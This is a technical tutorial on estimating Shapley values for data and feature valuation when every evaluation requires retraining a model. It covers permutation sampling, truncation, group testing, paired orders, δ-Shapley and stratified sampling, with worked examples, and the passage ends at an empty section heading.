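# Estimating Shapley Values When Every Evaluation Requires Retraining a Model

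## What is a Shapley value, and why does each evaluation cost a training run?

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing what a group achieves among its members. Machine learning researchers later adopted it to measure how much each training example, each supplier's dataset, or each input feature (such as a column of a table) contributes to a model's performance. Contributors with large positive values tend to raise performance and those with negative values tend to lower it, so people looking for mislabelled or harmful data often start with the negative values.

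Computing exact Shapley values requires training a model on every possible subset of the contributors, which is rarely practical with more than a dozen or so contributors. In practice, people estimate the values from a limited number of training runs. The score also changes between runs on the same data if the random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples) is different. An estimate can therefore be wrong because it leaves out most subsets, and also because the scores it uses are partly due to chance.

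### The definition

The n contributors are called *players*. A *coalition* S is any subset of them used together to train one model, and the *utility* v(S) is that model's score, which can be its accuracy, its loss, or the rate at which it shows some harmful behaviour. In *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) treat sources of preference data (records of which of two answers people liked better) as the players. The empty coalition is the language model before any alignment training, and v(S) could be the average grade that a separate reward model gives the language model's answers after it trains on the sources in S. One use they name is identifying which sources are responsible for undesirable behaviour.

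When player i joins a coalition S, the utility changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This is the player's *marginal contribution* to S. The Shapley value φ is a weighted average of these changes over all coalitions that lack i:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here N is the set of all players and |S| the number of players in S. The weights look arbitrary until one imagines the players arriving one at a time in random order. There are |S|! ways to arrange the players ahead of i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those behind, out of n! orders in all, so the weight is just the probability that i arrives to find exactly the coalition S. That gives a second form, which Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, set beside the first:

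$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\big]$$

The sum runs over all orders π, and P is the set of players before i in π. In the subset form, every coalition size gets the same total weight, 1/n, so models trained on the smallest coalitions count as much in total as models trained on the largest.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties. Efficiency means that the values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the whole gain over the empty coalition. Symmetry means that two players get the same value if they add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them. The null player property means that a player that never changes the utility gets zero. Linearity means that if one utility is the sum of two others, its values are the sums of theirs, so a value for a whole test set is the sum of the values for its individual items. *The Shapley Value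 in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates these properties with a game in which the players are input features and the utility is how well a model fits. In that game, symmetry gives identical features identical scores. Efficiency is the contested property, because someone who only wants to rank data has little use for values that add up to a set total. Dropping it allows a wider family of rules, the semivalues, which includes the Banzhaf value.

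### An example with three data sources

Suppose three sources A, B and C supply data for a two-class classifier, and utility is test accuracy. With no data the classifier guesses, so v(∅) = 0.50. Single sources give 0.70 for A, 0.66 for B and 0.52 for C. Pairs give 0.78 for A with B, 0.72 for A with C and 0.69 for B with C. All three together reach 0.80. The three sources can arrive in six orders:

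| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| A, C, B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| B, A, C | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| B, C, A | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| C, A, B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| C, B, A | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Average (φ) | 0.157 | 0.122 | 0.022 |

Every row adds up to 0.30, the gain from 0.50 to 0.80, so the averages do too (apart from rounding). A and B overlap. Alone they add 0.20 and 0.16, but together they add only 0.28. Whichever is added second is credited with less, and averaging over the orders splits that reduction between them.

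The Shapley value of A differs from the accuracy lost by deleting A from the full set. Deleting A lowers accuracy from 0.80 to 0.69, a loss of 0.11, while φ for A is 0.157. The larger figure includes A's contribution to small coalitions without B. The gap can be large when sources duplicate one another.

The values also depend on conventions that look harmless. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) lists several that practitioners rarely spell out: how to transform raw scores, how to weigh false positives against false negatives, and how to handle tiny coalitions. As an example of the last, suppose we change v(∅) from 0.50 to 0, on the view that no model means no utility, and keep the other seven scores. Each source then gains a third of 0.50, and the values become 0.323, 0.288 and 0.188. The order and the gaps stay the same, but C's share of the total rises from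 7% to about 24%, and a mildly harmful source with a value of −0.10 would have turned positive.

### Why each utility needs its own model

Of the eight numbers in the example, one was set by convention and the other seven each required a trained model. When the players are data, the definition makes this unavoidable, because v(S) is the score of a model trained only on S. A training example's influence is spread through the weights and mixed with that of everything else, so there is no separate part of the finished model to blank out. The direct way to learn what the model would have been without the example is to train without it. *Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats training as most of the computation in an evaluation; scoring the model on a test set takes little by comparison.

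There are two ways to evaluate a coalition of features. One is to drop the other columns before training and fit a separate model to each coalition, which requires a training run each time, just as with data. The other is to train a single model on all columns and hide some of them when it makes predictions. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) lists the original IME method of 2009, Shapley Net Effects and SPVIM among the methods that train separate models, and the much better known SHAP and KernelSHAP among those that hide inputs. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes three common ways of hiding a feature: replace it with a reference value, average the prediction over the feature's overall distribution, or average over its distribution given the visible features. Each requires some extra predictions but no further training.

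Retraining and masking can disagree badly, because retraining measures what a feature offers to a learning procedure, while masking measures how one finished model uses it. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) points out that the predictions of separately trained models do not depend on the full model at all. Suppose two columns are identical and the finished model happens to use only the first. Replacing the second with a reference value changes no prediction, so the second gets a value of zero. But a model retrained without the first column would use the second, so under retraining the two get equal values by symmetry. Averaging the finished model's predictions over the conditional distribution agrees with retraining in this case, since the visible column determines the hidden one. More generally, a perfect squared-error model predicts the average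 outcome given its inputs, so averaging its predictions over the hidden features, given the visible ones, yields what a perfect model trained on only the visible ones would predict. Real models are not perfect, however, and the conditional distribution is itself hard to estimate.

Computing exact Shapley values for n players takes 2ⁿ − 1 training runs, assuming the empty coalition needs none. For 10 players that is 1,023 runs, or about six weeks on one machine at an hour per run. For 20 players it is 1,048,575 runs, or about 120 years. For 100 players it is roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ runs, more than any budget could cover. *ShapleyLaw* (2026), which values the languages in a multilingual training mix, gives the same count of 2ᴷ − 1 pre-training runs for K languages.

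Computing the Shapley value of a single suspect source takes as many training runs as computing the values of all the sources. The formula for one player pairs every coalition that lacks it with the same coalition plus that player. Those pairs cover all 2ⁿ coalitions, each with a positive weight, so without some assumption about v, the value depends on every run. Yang and colleagues add that even when all the utilities are available, computing one player's value in a general game is #P-hard, which places it among counting problems with no known efficient algorithm.

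### Three things an estimate might be aiming at

So far v(S) has been a single number. Yang and colleagues keep it one by holding the hyperparameters and the training procedure fixed, so that v(S) varies only with the choice of S. That works for deterministic training. A neural network trained in the usual way gives a different score for each seed, and the observed score of run r on coalition S is better written as

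$$y_r(S)=v(S)+e_r(S)$$

where v(S) now stands for the *expected utility*, the average over seeds, and e is the *training noise*, with mean zero and variance σ². Heese, Mücke and colleagues (2023), in *Shapley Values with Uncertain Value Functions*, work out the definition in a more general setting. Their noise can have any distribution, even one whose mean changes with the coalition. They define a player's value as the expectation over both the random coalition and the noise, and prove that it equals the ordinary Shapley value of a noiseless but shifted utility. The shift comes entirely from the noise having a nonzero mean. Once v(S) is the expected utility that mean is zero, the shift vanishes, and all four axioms hold as before. Exact computation is what gets lost. R seeds per coalition bring the bill to R · 2ⁿ evaluations, and the result is still an estimate.

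*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured the noise by retraining models on many random subsets, with several seeds each, and comparing the variance of the noise with the variance of expected output across subsets. This noise-to-signal ratio varied widely between tasks. It was 3.43 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. At 3.43, the seed accounts for about 77% of the variance in a single run's output and the data for the rest. These ratios are medians for outputs on individual test items, with subsets all of one size, so they may not carry over to accuracy averaged over a whole test set.

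With that much noise, repeated valuations can disagree almost completely. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, estimated Shapley values for CIFAR-10 images under five training seeds and found an average rank correlation between runs of about 0.038, which is close to zero. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that even ground-truth attribution, which is computed by retraining rather than approximated, varies from run to run with initialisation and batch composition. We therefore need to decide which quantity we are estimating before we can ask how accurate an estimate is, and there are at least three candidates.

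**The value for expected utility** is φ computed from v(S) as just defined. It measures what a player adds, on average, to the models a training recipe produces. Wang and Jia call the redefinition a natural choice but note that averaging over seeds multiplies the number of training runs. This value is the right target when the next model does not exist yet, for instance when a developer must decide whether to license a dataset or keep a suspect source out of the next training run. The developer can't know in advance which seeds will give better results, so the decision should be based on the average.

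An average over training runs can miss some effects of the data. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, found training examples that drastically change the distribution of a measurement across runs without necessarily changing its mean. A developer worried that one run in fifty will produce a dangerous model can score each model 1 if it crosses the danger threshold and 0 if it does not. Expected utility is then the probability of a dangerous model, and the Shapley values divide up that probability.

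**The value for one fixed seed.** Hold the randomness fixed and the score becomes a deterministic function of the coalition, with ordinary Shapley values of its own. By linearity, the average of these values over all seeds is the value for expected utility. Fixing the seed takes some care, because a coalition with fewer examples cannot go through the same batches. Watson, Kujawa and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation*, describe one solution: keep a single ordering of all the examples and let each coalition's run visit its own members in that order. The resulting values suit debugging, exact reproduction of a pipeline, and tests of an estimator in which one wants sampling error and nothing else. They are a poor guide to what another seed would have given. In an experiment reported in *f-INE* (2025), swapping just two images in the training order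 of a small digit classifier was enough to make the scores of three popular attribution methods inconsistent. (Those methods do not compute Shapley values, but they have the same randomness to contend with.)

**The contribution to one released model.** When an investigator asks which data caused a deployed model M's bad behavior, Watson and colleagues observe, the expected-utility value measures contributions to the whole range of models that M's training algorithm could have produced, rather than to M itself. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) go further in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*. They argue that retraining-based values give the data the same scores for every model that a given algorithm produces from a dataset, while in most real cases people care about the particular model they deployed.

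*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) splits the expected squared error of any prediction about a freshly trained model into two parts. The first is the squared distance between the prediction and the expected output, which a better method can shrink. The second is the variance of the output across seeds, written σ² here, which no data attribution method can reduce. This variance is zero if we fix the initialisation and data order that produced M.

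That reduces the question about M to a fixed-seed value, computed with M's own seed. This is one reasonable reading, but it still credits a source for its effect on small coalitions whose models are very different from M. Wang, Mittal and colleagues instead add up each example's effect on the loss at every step of the run that produced M, which requires no retraining. The two methods can give different answers, and neither is simply a faster way to compute the other. Wang, Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that the expected-utility value is still better for questions about the learning process in general.

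### What "accurate" can mean

Once the target is settled, the standard way to state accuracy is an (ε, δ) guarantee: a promise that the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Write φ̂ for the list of n estimates. Then

$$\Pr\big(\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert\le\varepsilon\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

and what the promise is worth depends on how one measures the distance. The ℓ2 norm takes the square root of the summed squared errors, so it judges the whole list at once. The ℓ∞ norm takes the single largest error, so it says that every player, including the unluckiest, is within ε.

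An ℓ2 error of at most ε guarantees an ℓ∞ error of at most ε, but the reverse isn't true. If each of 100 players is off by 0.01, the ℓ∞ error is 0.01 but the ℓ2 error is 0.1. With n players, guaranteeing an ℓ2 error of ε by bounding each player's error separately means keeping each one below ε/√n. Since the number of samples usually grows as the inverse square of the error, this takes n times as many samples. The bounds that Jia and colleagues cite for a basic sampling method fit this pattern, growing as n log n for ℓ∞ and n² log n for ℓ2. The headline bounds of two estimators therefore can't be compared directly if one uses ℓ2 and the other ℓ∞.

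Many proofs treat v(S) as noiseless, so the probability δ in their guarantees covers only the random draw of coalitions. If the target is the Shapley value for expected utility, δ must also cover the randomness from training seeds, which these proofs leave out.

How accurate the estimates must be depends on whether they are used for ranking, sign or size. Wang and Jia note that an ℓ∞ error of at most ε preserves the order of two players if their true values are at least 2ε apart. In the three-source example, A leads B by 0.035, so ε must be no more than 0.0175 to secure that order, while 0.05 is enough to put B above C. The sign of an estimate is correct if the true value is further than ε from zero, which for C requires an ε below 0.0217. Estimating size requires the smallest error. To know C's value to within a tenth of itself, as a payment scheme might require, ε has to be about 0.0022.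 Under the 1/ε² rule, that takes about 65 times as many samples as settling the order of A and B.

With many players, it can be feasible to find the few whose values stand out even when a complete ranking is not. Jia and colleagues looked at the values of 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and found that most were close to the mean and only a few were significant. Ranking the images near the mean would require resolving tiny differences in value. Finding the few that stand out requires only that ε be at most half the gap between their values and the rest.

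## How does permutation sampling spend the training budget?

The Shapley value is an average over every order in which the players could arrive. Permutation sampling estimates it by averaging over a random sample of those orders. Rozemberczki and colleagues trace the method to a 2009 paper by Castro, Gómez and Tejada. It works as follows:

1. Draw one of the n! orders at random, each with the same probability.
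2. Start from the empty coalition. Add the first player and train a model on its data, then add the second and train a new model on both, and continue until all n players are in.
3. Record each player's marginal contribution.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average each player's contributions.

In the example with three data sources, one order takes three runs and yields one row of the table.

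Each order requires n training runs, so T orders require m = nT runs. Each model's score helps estimate the values of only two players, the one who has just joined and the one who joins next. With 100 players, a budget of 1,000 runs covers ten orders and so gives only ten marginal contributions per player.

The estimator is unbiased. All orders are equally likely, so player i's expected contribution in one random order is its average over all n! orders, which is φᵢ by definition. Averaging over T orders leaves the expectation unchanged. Training noise has mean zero for every coalition, so the expected difference between two observed scores is still the difference between the two coalitions' expected utilities. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026) point out in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* that the noise does add to the estimator's variance.

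### How many orders does a guarantee take?

Jia and colleagues derive a guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent bounded quantities can stray from its mean. If utilities span a range r, a marginal contribution lies between −r and r, an interval of width 2r. For one player and T orders, the inequality gives

$$\Pr\big(|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2Tt^2}{(2r)^2}\right)=2\exp\!\left(-\frac{Tt^2}{2r^2}\right)$$

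The chance that at least one of the n players is off by t or more is at most n times this. For an ℓ2 error of ε we set t = ε/√n, as before, and require the total failure probability to be at most δ:

$$2n\exp\!\left(-\frac{T\varepsilon^2}{2nr^2}\right)\le\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad T\ge\frac{2r^2n}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

With n = 100, r = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 20,000 and the logarithm is about 8.29. Their product is roughly 166,000 orders, or 16.6 million training runs. At an hour per run, that would take about 1,900 years on one machine.

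In practice the error falls much faster than this. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the contributions, which is −1 to +1, but adding one of a hundred sources usually changes accuracy by a few percentage points at most. If each player's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected squared ℓ2 error after T orders is 100 × 0.05²/T, which reaches 0.1² after 25 orders, or 2,500 runs.

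That figure is a typical error, not a guaranteed limit. Rozemberczki and colleagues mention two kinds of bound that apply when the variance is known. The first uses the central limit theorem and holds only approximately, for large samples. The second uses Chebyshev's inequality and holds for any number of orders. With a standard deviation of 0.05, matching the guarantee above takes about 300 orders using the first and 50,000 using the second.

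The derivation also treats the players separately, although their contributions in each order must add up to v(N) − v(∅). If adding a player never lowers the utility, these contributions are nonnegative and their squares sum to at most r². The expected squared ℓ2 error is then at most r²/T, regardless of the number of players. By Markov's inequality, 2,000 orders are enough for the guarantee that took 166,000 before. Jia and colleagues combine the same assumption with the pattern they saw in the handwritten digits, where only a few values stand out. Their "compressive permutation sampling" recovers the values from random weighted sums of the contributions, using on the order of n log log n runs. On 1,000 such digits, it needed fewer samples than the plain method, though the advantage became less evident as the number of samples grew. Neither result helps much in a search for harmful data,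 because harmful players lower the utility and so violate the assumption.

An ℓ2 error of 0.1 is also a loose target. It allows all 100 players to be off by 0.01, but if they share a gain of 0.30 in accuracy, their average value is only 0.003. The error is larger with a budget of 1,000 runs, where ten contributions per player and a standard deviation of 0.05 give a standard error of about 0.016, about five times the average value. That is precise enough to detect a source whose value is around −0.10, but not to rank the ordinary ones.

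Adding players makes the value being estimated even smaller. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, prove that one source's value typically shrinks like (log n)/n as the number of sources n grows. They assume that the utility depends smoothly on the mix of data and that the other sources are independent draws from one population. An estimate is useful in relative terms only if its error shrinks faster than the value does. Going from 100 to 1,000 sources makes (log n)/n nearly seven times smaller, while each order requires ten times as many training runs.

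### Stopping each order early

The last models in an order have the largest training sets, and their scores usually change the least. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, use this in truncated Monte Carlo. They first train once on the full dataset to get v(N). Before each new run in an order, they compare the latest score with v(N). Once the gap is smaller than a "performance tolerance", they stop training for that order and give every remaining player a contribution of zero.

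Stopping a quarter of the way through each order cuts three quarters of the training runs. If training time is proportional to the size of the training set, it cuts total training time by about 94%, since the first quarter of the positions takes only a sixteenth of the total. Ghorbani and Zou tested fixed cut-offs on synthetic data and found that values from the first 25% of each order had a rank correlation of around 0.8 with values from complete orders. They also compared the full method with exact values for logistic regression on 4 to 14 data points and found correlations between 0.984 and 0.995.

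Truncation makes the estimator biased, and sampling more orders doesn't remove the bias. In the three-source example, with a tolerance of 0.03, the score of A and B together (0.78) is close enough to 0.80 to stop. C then gets zero in the two orders where it comes last, which lowers its value from 0.022 to 0.015 and leaves the values of A and B unchanged.

With exact scores, the skipped contributions in any order add up to less than the tolerance, so the sum of all the values is nearly right. Individual values can still be badly wrong, because a large harmful contribution may cancel several helpful ones among those skipped. The rule is also risky when the utility is the rate of a rare behaviour. If the full model shows the behaviour 2% of the time, the empty coalition's model never does, and the tolerance is 3%, every order stops before its first training run and every player gets a value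 of zero.

Ghorbani and Zou set the tolerance by scoring one fixed predictor on many bootstrap samples of the test set (random resamples drawn with replacement). This measures the uncertainty from a finite test set but not the training noise, because the predictor never changes. For a model with 80% accuracy on 1,000 test items, the bootstrap standard deviation is about 0.013, and the variation between seeds can easily be as large. When one compares two models on the same test items, part of the test-set error cancels, but noise from independent seeds does not.

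When the tolerance is close to the size of the training noise, an order can stop too soon by chance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.013, the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.013, and the score for the full dataset is exactly right. At a position where expected utility is still 0.039 below its final level, the new score has about a 2.3% chance of landing within the tolerance. Over 30 such positions, about half of the orders stop too soon.

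With these early stops, the estimates are also no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. In a complete order, a lucky score raises one player's contribution and lowers the next player's by the same amount. If the order stops on that score, the first player keeps the gain, and the offsetting drop in the next player's contribution never enters the average. Any player may join at that point, so the estimates mix luck with real contributions, and players whose effects show only in large coalitions lose the most credit.

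An error in the score for the full dataset is worse, because every order is compared with that score. If the full-data run scored unusually high by chance, training continues along each order long after expected utility has levelled off, until another run happens to score similarly high. Averaging several full-data runs reduces this error, and requiring several consecutive scores within the tolerance makes stops caused by chance rarer. A wider tolerance also reduces such stops near the final level of utility, but discards more real contributions.

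### Group testing

Permutation sampling gets little from each model, since a score helps to estimate at most two players' values. Jia and colleagues designed an estimator with much more sample reuse, borrowing from group testing, in which a laboratory pools many samples and works out from the pooled results which ones are defective. Their starting point is a formula for the difference between two players' values:

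$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\binom{n-2}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\big]$$

Each test trains one model on a random coalition. The algorithm first draws a size k between 1 and n − 1 with probability

$$q(k)=\frac{1}{Z}\left(\frac1k+\frac1{n-k}\right),\qquad Z=2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac1k$$

and then picks k players at random. To estimate φᵢ − φⱼ, it adds the scores of the coalitions that contain i but not j, subtracts those that contain j but not i, and multiplies the result by Z divided by the number of tests. The probabilities q(k) are chosen so that the expected result is exactly the difference in the formula. Finally, it looks for n values that add up to the total gain and whose differences all lie within ε/(2√n) of the estimated ones. The number of runs needed grows like n(log n)², compared with n² log n for permutation sampling.

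Wang and Jia tighten the analysis and simplify the algorithm in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (2023). They add a dummy player that never changes the utility, so its value is zero and each real player's value equals the difference between that value and the dummy's. The algorithm then has to estimate only n differences instead of n(n − 1)/2, and it no longer has to solve a system of inequalities. The dummy has no data, so it requires no extra training.

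These constants matter at realistic sizes. For the earlier case of 100 players, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the original formula requires about 69 million runs, four times as many as permutation sampling. The tighter analysis lowers this to 20 million, and adding the dummy player lowers it to 3.2 million.

Better bounds have not produced visibly better estimates. Jia and colleagues reported that group testing ran several orders of magnitude faster than permutation sampling on large datasets. But Wang and Jia list several later studies in which it did not perform observably better, and their own tests of the improved version found no significant advantage in accuracy. One reason is that many runs give no information about how a given pair of players differ. Only a fraction 2/Z of the coalitions include exactly one of the two, which is 19% for 100 players and 13% for 1,000.

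The other reason is variance. Permutation sampling measures a marginal contribution as the small difference between two similar models' scores, while group testing averages large positive and negative terms that mostly cancel. With 100 players, Z is about 10.4, so a model that scores 0.80 adds 8.3 or −8.3 to an average whose expected value may be only 0.01. If all scores were near 0.80, group testing would need about 130,000 runs to estimate the difference between two players' values with a standard error of 0.01. Permutation sampling estimates every player's value with that standard error in 2,500 runs if contributions have a standard deviation of 0.05. Subtracting a typical score from every result would make group testing's terms much smaller without changing the expected difference, but the variation in score between coalitions would remain.

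### Reversed orders

An improvement that needs less computation is to use each sampled order twice, once forwards and once backwards, as *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) does in its experiments. A player who joins early in one order joins late in the other. Players usually add most to small coalitions, so a high contribution in one order tends to be paired with a low one in the other, and their average varies less than it would across two unrelated orders.

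In the three-source example, A's contribution in a single order is between 0.11 and 0.20. Averaging over an order and its reverse gives 0.155 or 0.160, depending on the pair, which is close to the true value of 0.157.

If a player's contribution in a random order has variance s² and correlation ρ with its contribution in the reversed order, then averaging over K such pairs gives an estimate with variance s²(1 + ρ)/(2K). Using 2K independent orders gives s²/(2K). *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) states that pairing helps a player's estimate exactly when ρ is negative, and can hurt when it is positive. Suppose a harmful behaviour appears only once more than half of an odd number of players have joined. The player in the middle position gets all the credit and stays in the middle when the order is reversed, so the second order in each pair gives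 the same contributions as the first, and half of the training budget is wasted.

In *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023), the players are the features of a linear model. Pairing often made the estimates converge more than twice as fast on well-conditioned data, but helped little on poorly conditioned data, where some features are nearly combinations of others.

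### Training only on small coalitions

Truncation relies on late contributions being small. Watson and colleagues derive this from uniform stability, which means that removing one example from a training set of size k changes the loss on any test item by at most c/k, for some constant c. Regularised logistic regression and other methods with strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum) are uniformly stable. A marginal contribution to a coalition of size k is then at most c/k, and the number of samples needed to estimate the average contribution at that size falls as 1/k².

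If contributions fall exactly as 1/k, where k is the coalition size, then with 1,000 players the coalitions of up to 100 account for about 69% of a player's value. Models trained on these coalitions also take the least compute to train. But very small training sets give erratic models, so Watson and colleagues propose *δ-Shapley*, which averages contributions only over a band of coalition sizes. They tried a middle band, from a third to two thirds of the dataset, and a low band, from 20% to 30%.

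Their values had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.98 with ordinary Monte Carlo estimates, and the computation was up to 9.9 times faster. The largest speedup was for logistic regression on small images of digits. For a small neural network that classified images as tops or shirts, the middle band reduced the time from about 28 hours to 17, with a correlation of 0.91. When training started from a pre-trained network, using coalitions of about 20 images made the computation four times faster, with a correlation of 0.84.

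δ-Shapley is a different semivalue, and more samples do not bring it closer to the Shapley value. Under the same 1/k pattern with 1,000 players, the middle band gives every player about 28% of its Shapley value. The ranking survives but the sizes do not, which would matter for payments.

The assumptions also hold less well for neural networks. Their losses are not convex, so the stability result that Watson and colleagues use holds only on average over the randomness in training. It also requires step sizes that shrink over time, and its bound loosens as training gets longer. Stability limits changes in loss, but a small change in loss can flip a decision and so change the accuracy or the rate of a harmful behaviour by much more. A method that trains only on small coalitions can completely miss the cause of a behaviour that emerges only when the model has seen enough examples of it.

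### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) says permutation sampling performs close to the state of the art. *PolySHAP* (2026) lists it among the four most accurate methods in a recent benchmark, but reports more accurate estimates from its own method, which fits a polynomial to the scores.

How permutation sampling compares with KernelSHAP depends on whether one counts samples or training runs. *Shapley Values* (2025) compared reversed pairs of orders with a paired version of KernelSHAP, which fits a weighted regression to the scores of sampled coalitions. The reversed orders gave clearly smaller errors per sample. But with ten players, one pair of orders takes 20 evaluations, while one KernelSHAP pair takes two. After adjusting for this, the paper concludes that KernelSHAP is preferable when evaluations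 account for most of the computation, as they do when each one requires retraining.

One comparison on data valuation had the opposite result. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) gave several estimators the same computing time as an exact algorithm. Permutation sampling detected corrupted targets almost as well as the exact values, with a median AUROC of 0.962 against 0.963 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), while KernelSHAP reached 0.655. Ranking the points was harder than detection, and in one of the tests two runs of permutation sampling differed on 179 of the 800 top points. Owen sampling, which includes each player in a coalition with a randomly drawn probability, ranked the points better in the same time, partly because it could compute every point's marginal contribution from one coalition. Nearest-neighbour models make that possible, but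 with retraining each of those contributions would need another training run.

By November 2026, the leading general-purpose methods fit a fast surrogate model to the observed scores. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) treats three of these methods, but not permutation sampling, as the state of the art among methods that fix their sampling scheme in advance. A surrogate can use every score to estimate every player's value, whereas permutation sampling with 100 players needs 100 training runs to complete a single order.

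## What does sampling each subset size separately gain?

In permutation sampling, the number of players already present when player i joins is random. Contributions usually shrink as coalitions grow, so a player that happens to join mostly small coalitions looks more valuable than it is. Stratified sampling prevents this by fixing in advance how many samples to take at each coalition size. The coalitions of a given size form a *stratum*.

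Because every coalition size has the same total weight, 1/n, the Shapley value is a plain average of n terms:

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\phi_{i,k},\qquad \phi_{i,k}=\binom{n-1}{k}^{-1}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\},\,|S|=k}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here φᵢ,ₖ is the player's mean marginal contribution to coalitions of size k. To estimate it, one draws random coalitions of size k, trains a model on each with and without player i, and averages the differences. The average of these estimates over all n coalition sizes estimates φᵢ. Tamine and colleagues point out that this estimator is unbiased, because the estimate for each size is an unbiased estimate of φᵢ,ₖ.

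In the three-source example, A adds 0.20 to the empty coalition, 0.12 or 0.20 to one other source (a mean of 0.16), and 0.11 to the other two together. The average of 0.20, 0.16 and 0.11 is 0.157, as before.

### The variance between sizes

Let τₖ² be the variance of player i's contribution among coalitions of size k. If the size is random too, the variance of one contribution has two parts:

$$s^2=\frac1n\sum_{k}\tau_k^2+\frac1n\sum_{k}(\phi_{i,k}-\phi_i)^2$$

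The left-hand sum is the average variance within sizes, and the right-hand sum is the variance between them. Permutation sampling with T orders has variance s²/T, which includes both. A stratified estimate with tₖ contributions at size k has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac1{n^2}\sum_k\frac{\tau_k^2}{t_k}$$

If the T contributions are divided equally, tₖ = T/n, and the variance of the estimate becomes the average of the τₖ², divided by T. Differences between sizes no longer add variance, because every size appears exactly as often as the definition requires. For source A, s² is 0.00189, of which 0.00136 lies between sizes, so stratifying removes 72% of the variance.

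Stratification reduces variance less when the methods are compared at equal numbers of training runs. In permutation sampling, consecutive players share a model, so each contribution takes one run on average, while a stratified contribution drawn for a single player takes two. Stratification therefore helps only if more than half of the variance lies between subset sizes. For A, the variance falls by 44% instead of 72%.

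Rotation avoids the extra runs by starting from one random order and repeatedly moving the first player to the end until every player has occupied every position once. Each contribution again takes one run, but a full rotation takes about n² runs, or 10,000 for 100 players. Contributions at different sizes are also no longer independent, so the variance formula above does not apply.

### How many samples should each size get?

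An extra contribution at size k lowers the sum in the variance formula by about τₖ²/tₖ². If this reduction were larger at one size than at another, moving a sample to the size with the larger reduction would lower the variance. At the optimum the reduction is therefore equal at every size, so tₖ is proportional to τₖ. This is *Neyman allocation*, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. The variance becomes the square of the average τₖ, divided by T, so the gain over an equal split depends on how much the τₖ differ. If the compute cₖ needed to train a model also varies with size, the best tₖ is proportional to τₖ/√cₖ, which shifts samples towards small coalitions.

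Suppose the coalition sizes are divided into three equally weighted strata, small, medium and large, in which a player's mean contributions are 0.12, 0.03 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. The player's Shapley value is the mean of the three, 0.05. With 100 contributions sampled at random sizes, the standard error is 0.0064. Splitting the 100 equally among the strata lowers it to 0.0039. Neyman allocation takes 60, 30 and 10 contributions from the three strata and lowers it to 0.0033.

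The standard deviation within each stratum isn't known beforehand, so a two-stage procedure estimates it. The first stage samples a few contributions from each stratum and computes their standard deviation. The second stage divides the rest of the budget among the strata according to those estimates.

A small pilot can miss rare, large effects. Suppose that in one stratum a player lowers utility by 0.50 in 5% of coalitions and changes nothing in the others, so its mean contribution is −0.025. A pilot of five contributions misses every harmful case 77% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the stratum gets no further runs. If the pilot results also count in the final average, the estimate is biased. Even if the stratum gets very many further runs whenever the pilot finds a harmful case, the expected estimate is about −0.006, less than a quarter of the true harm. Guaranteeing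 every stratum some second-stage runs and averaging only those removes the bias, but wastes the pilot runs.

### Variance-reduced data Shapley

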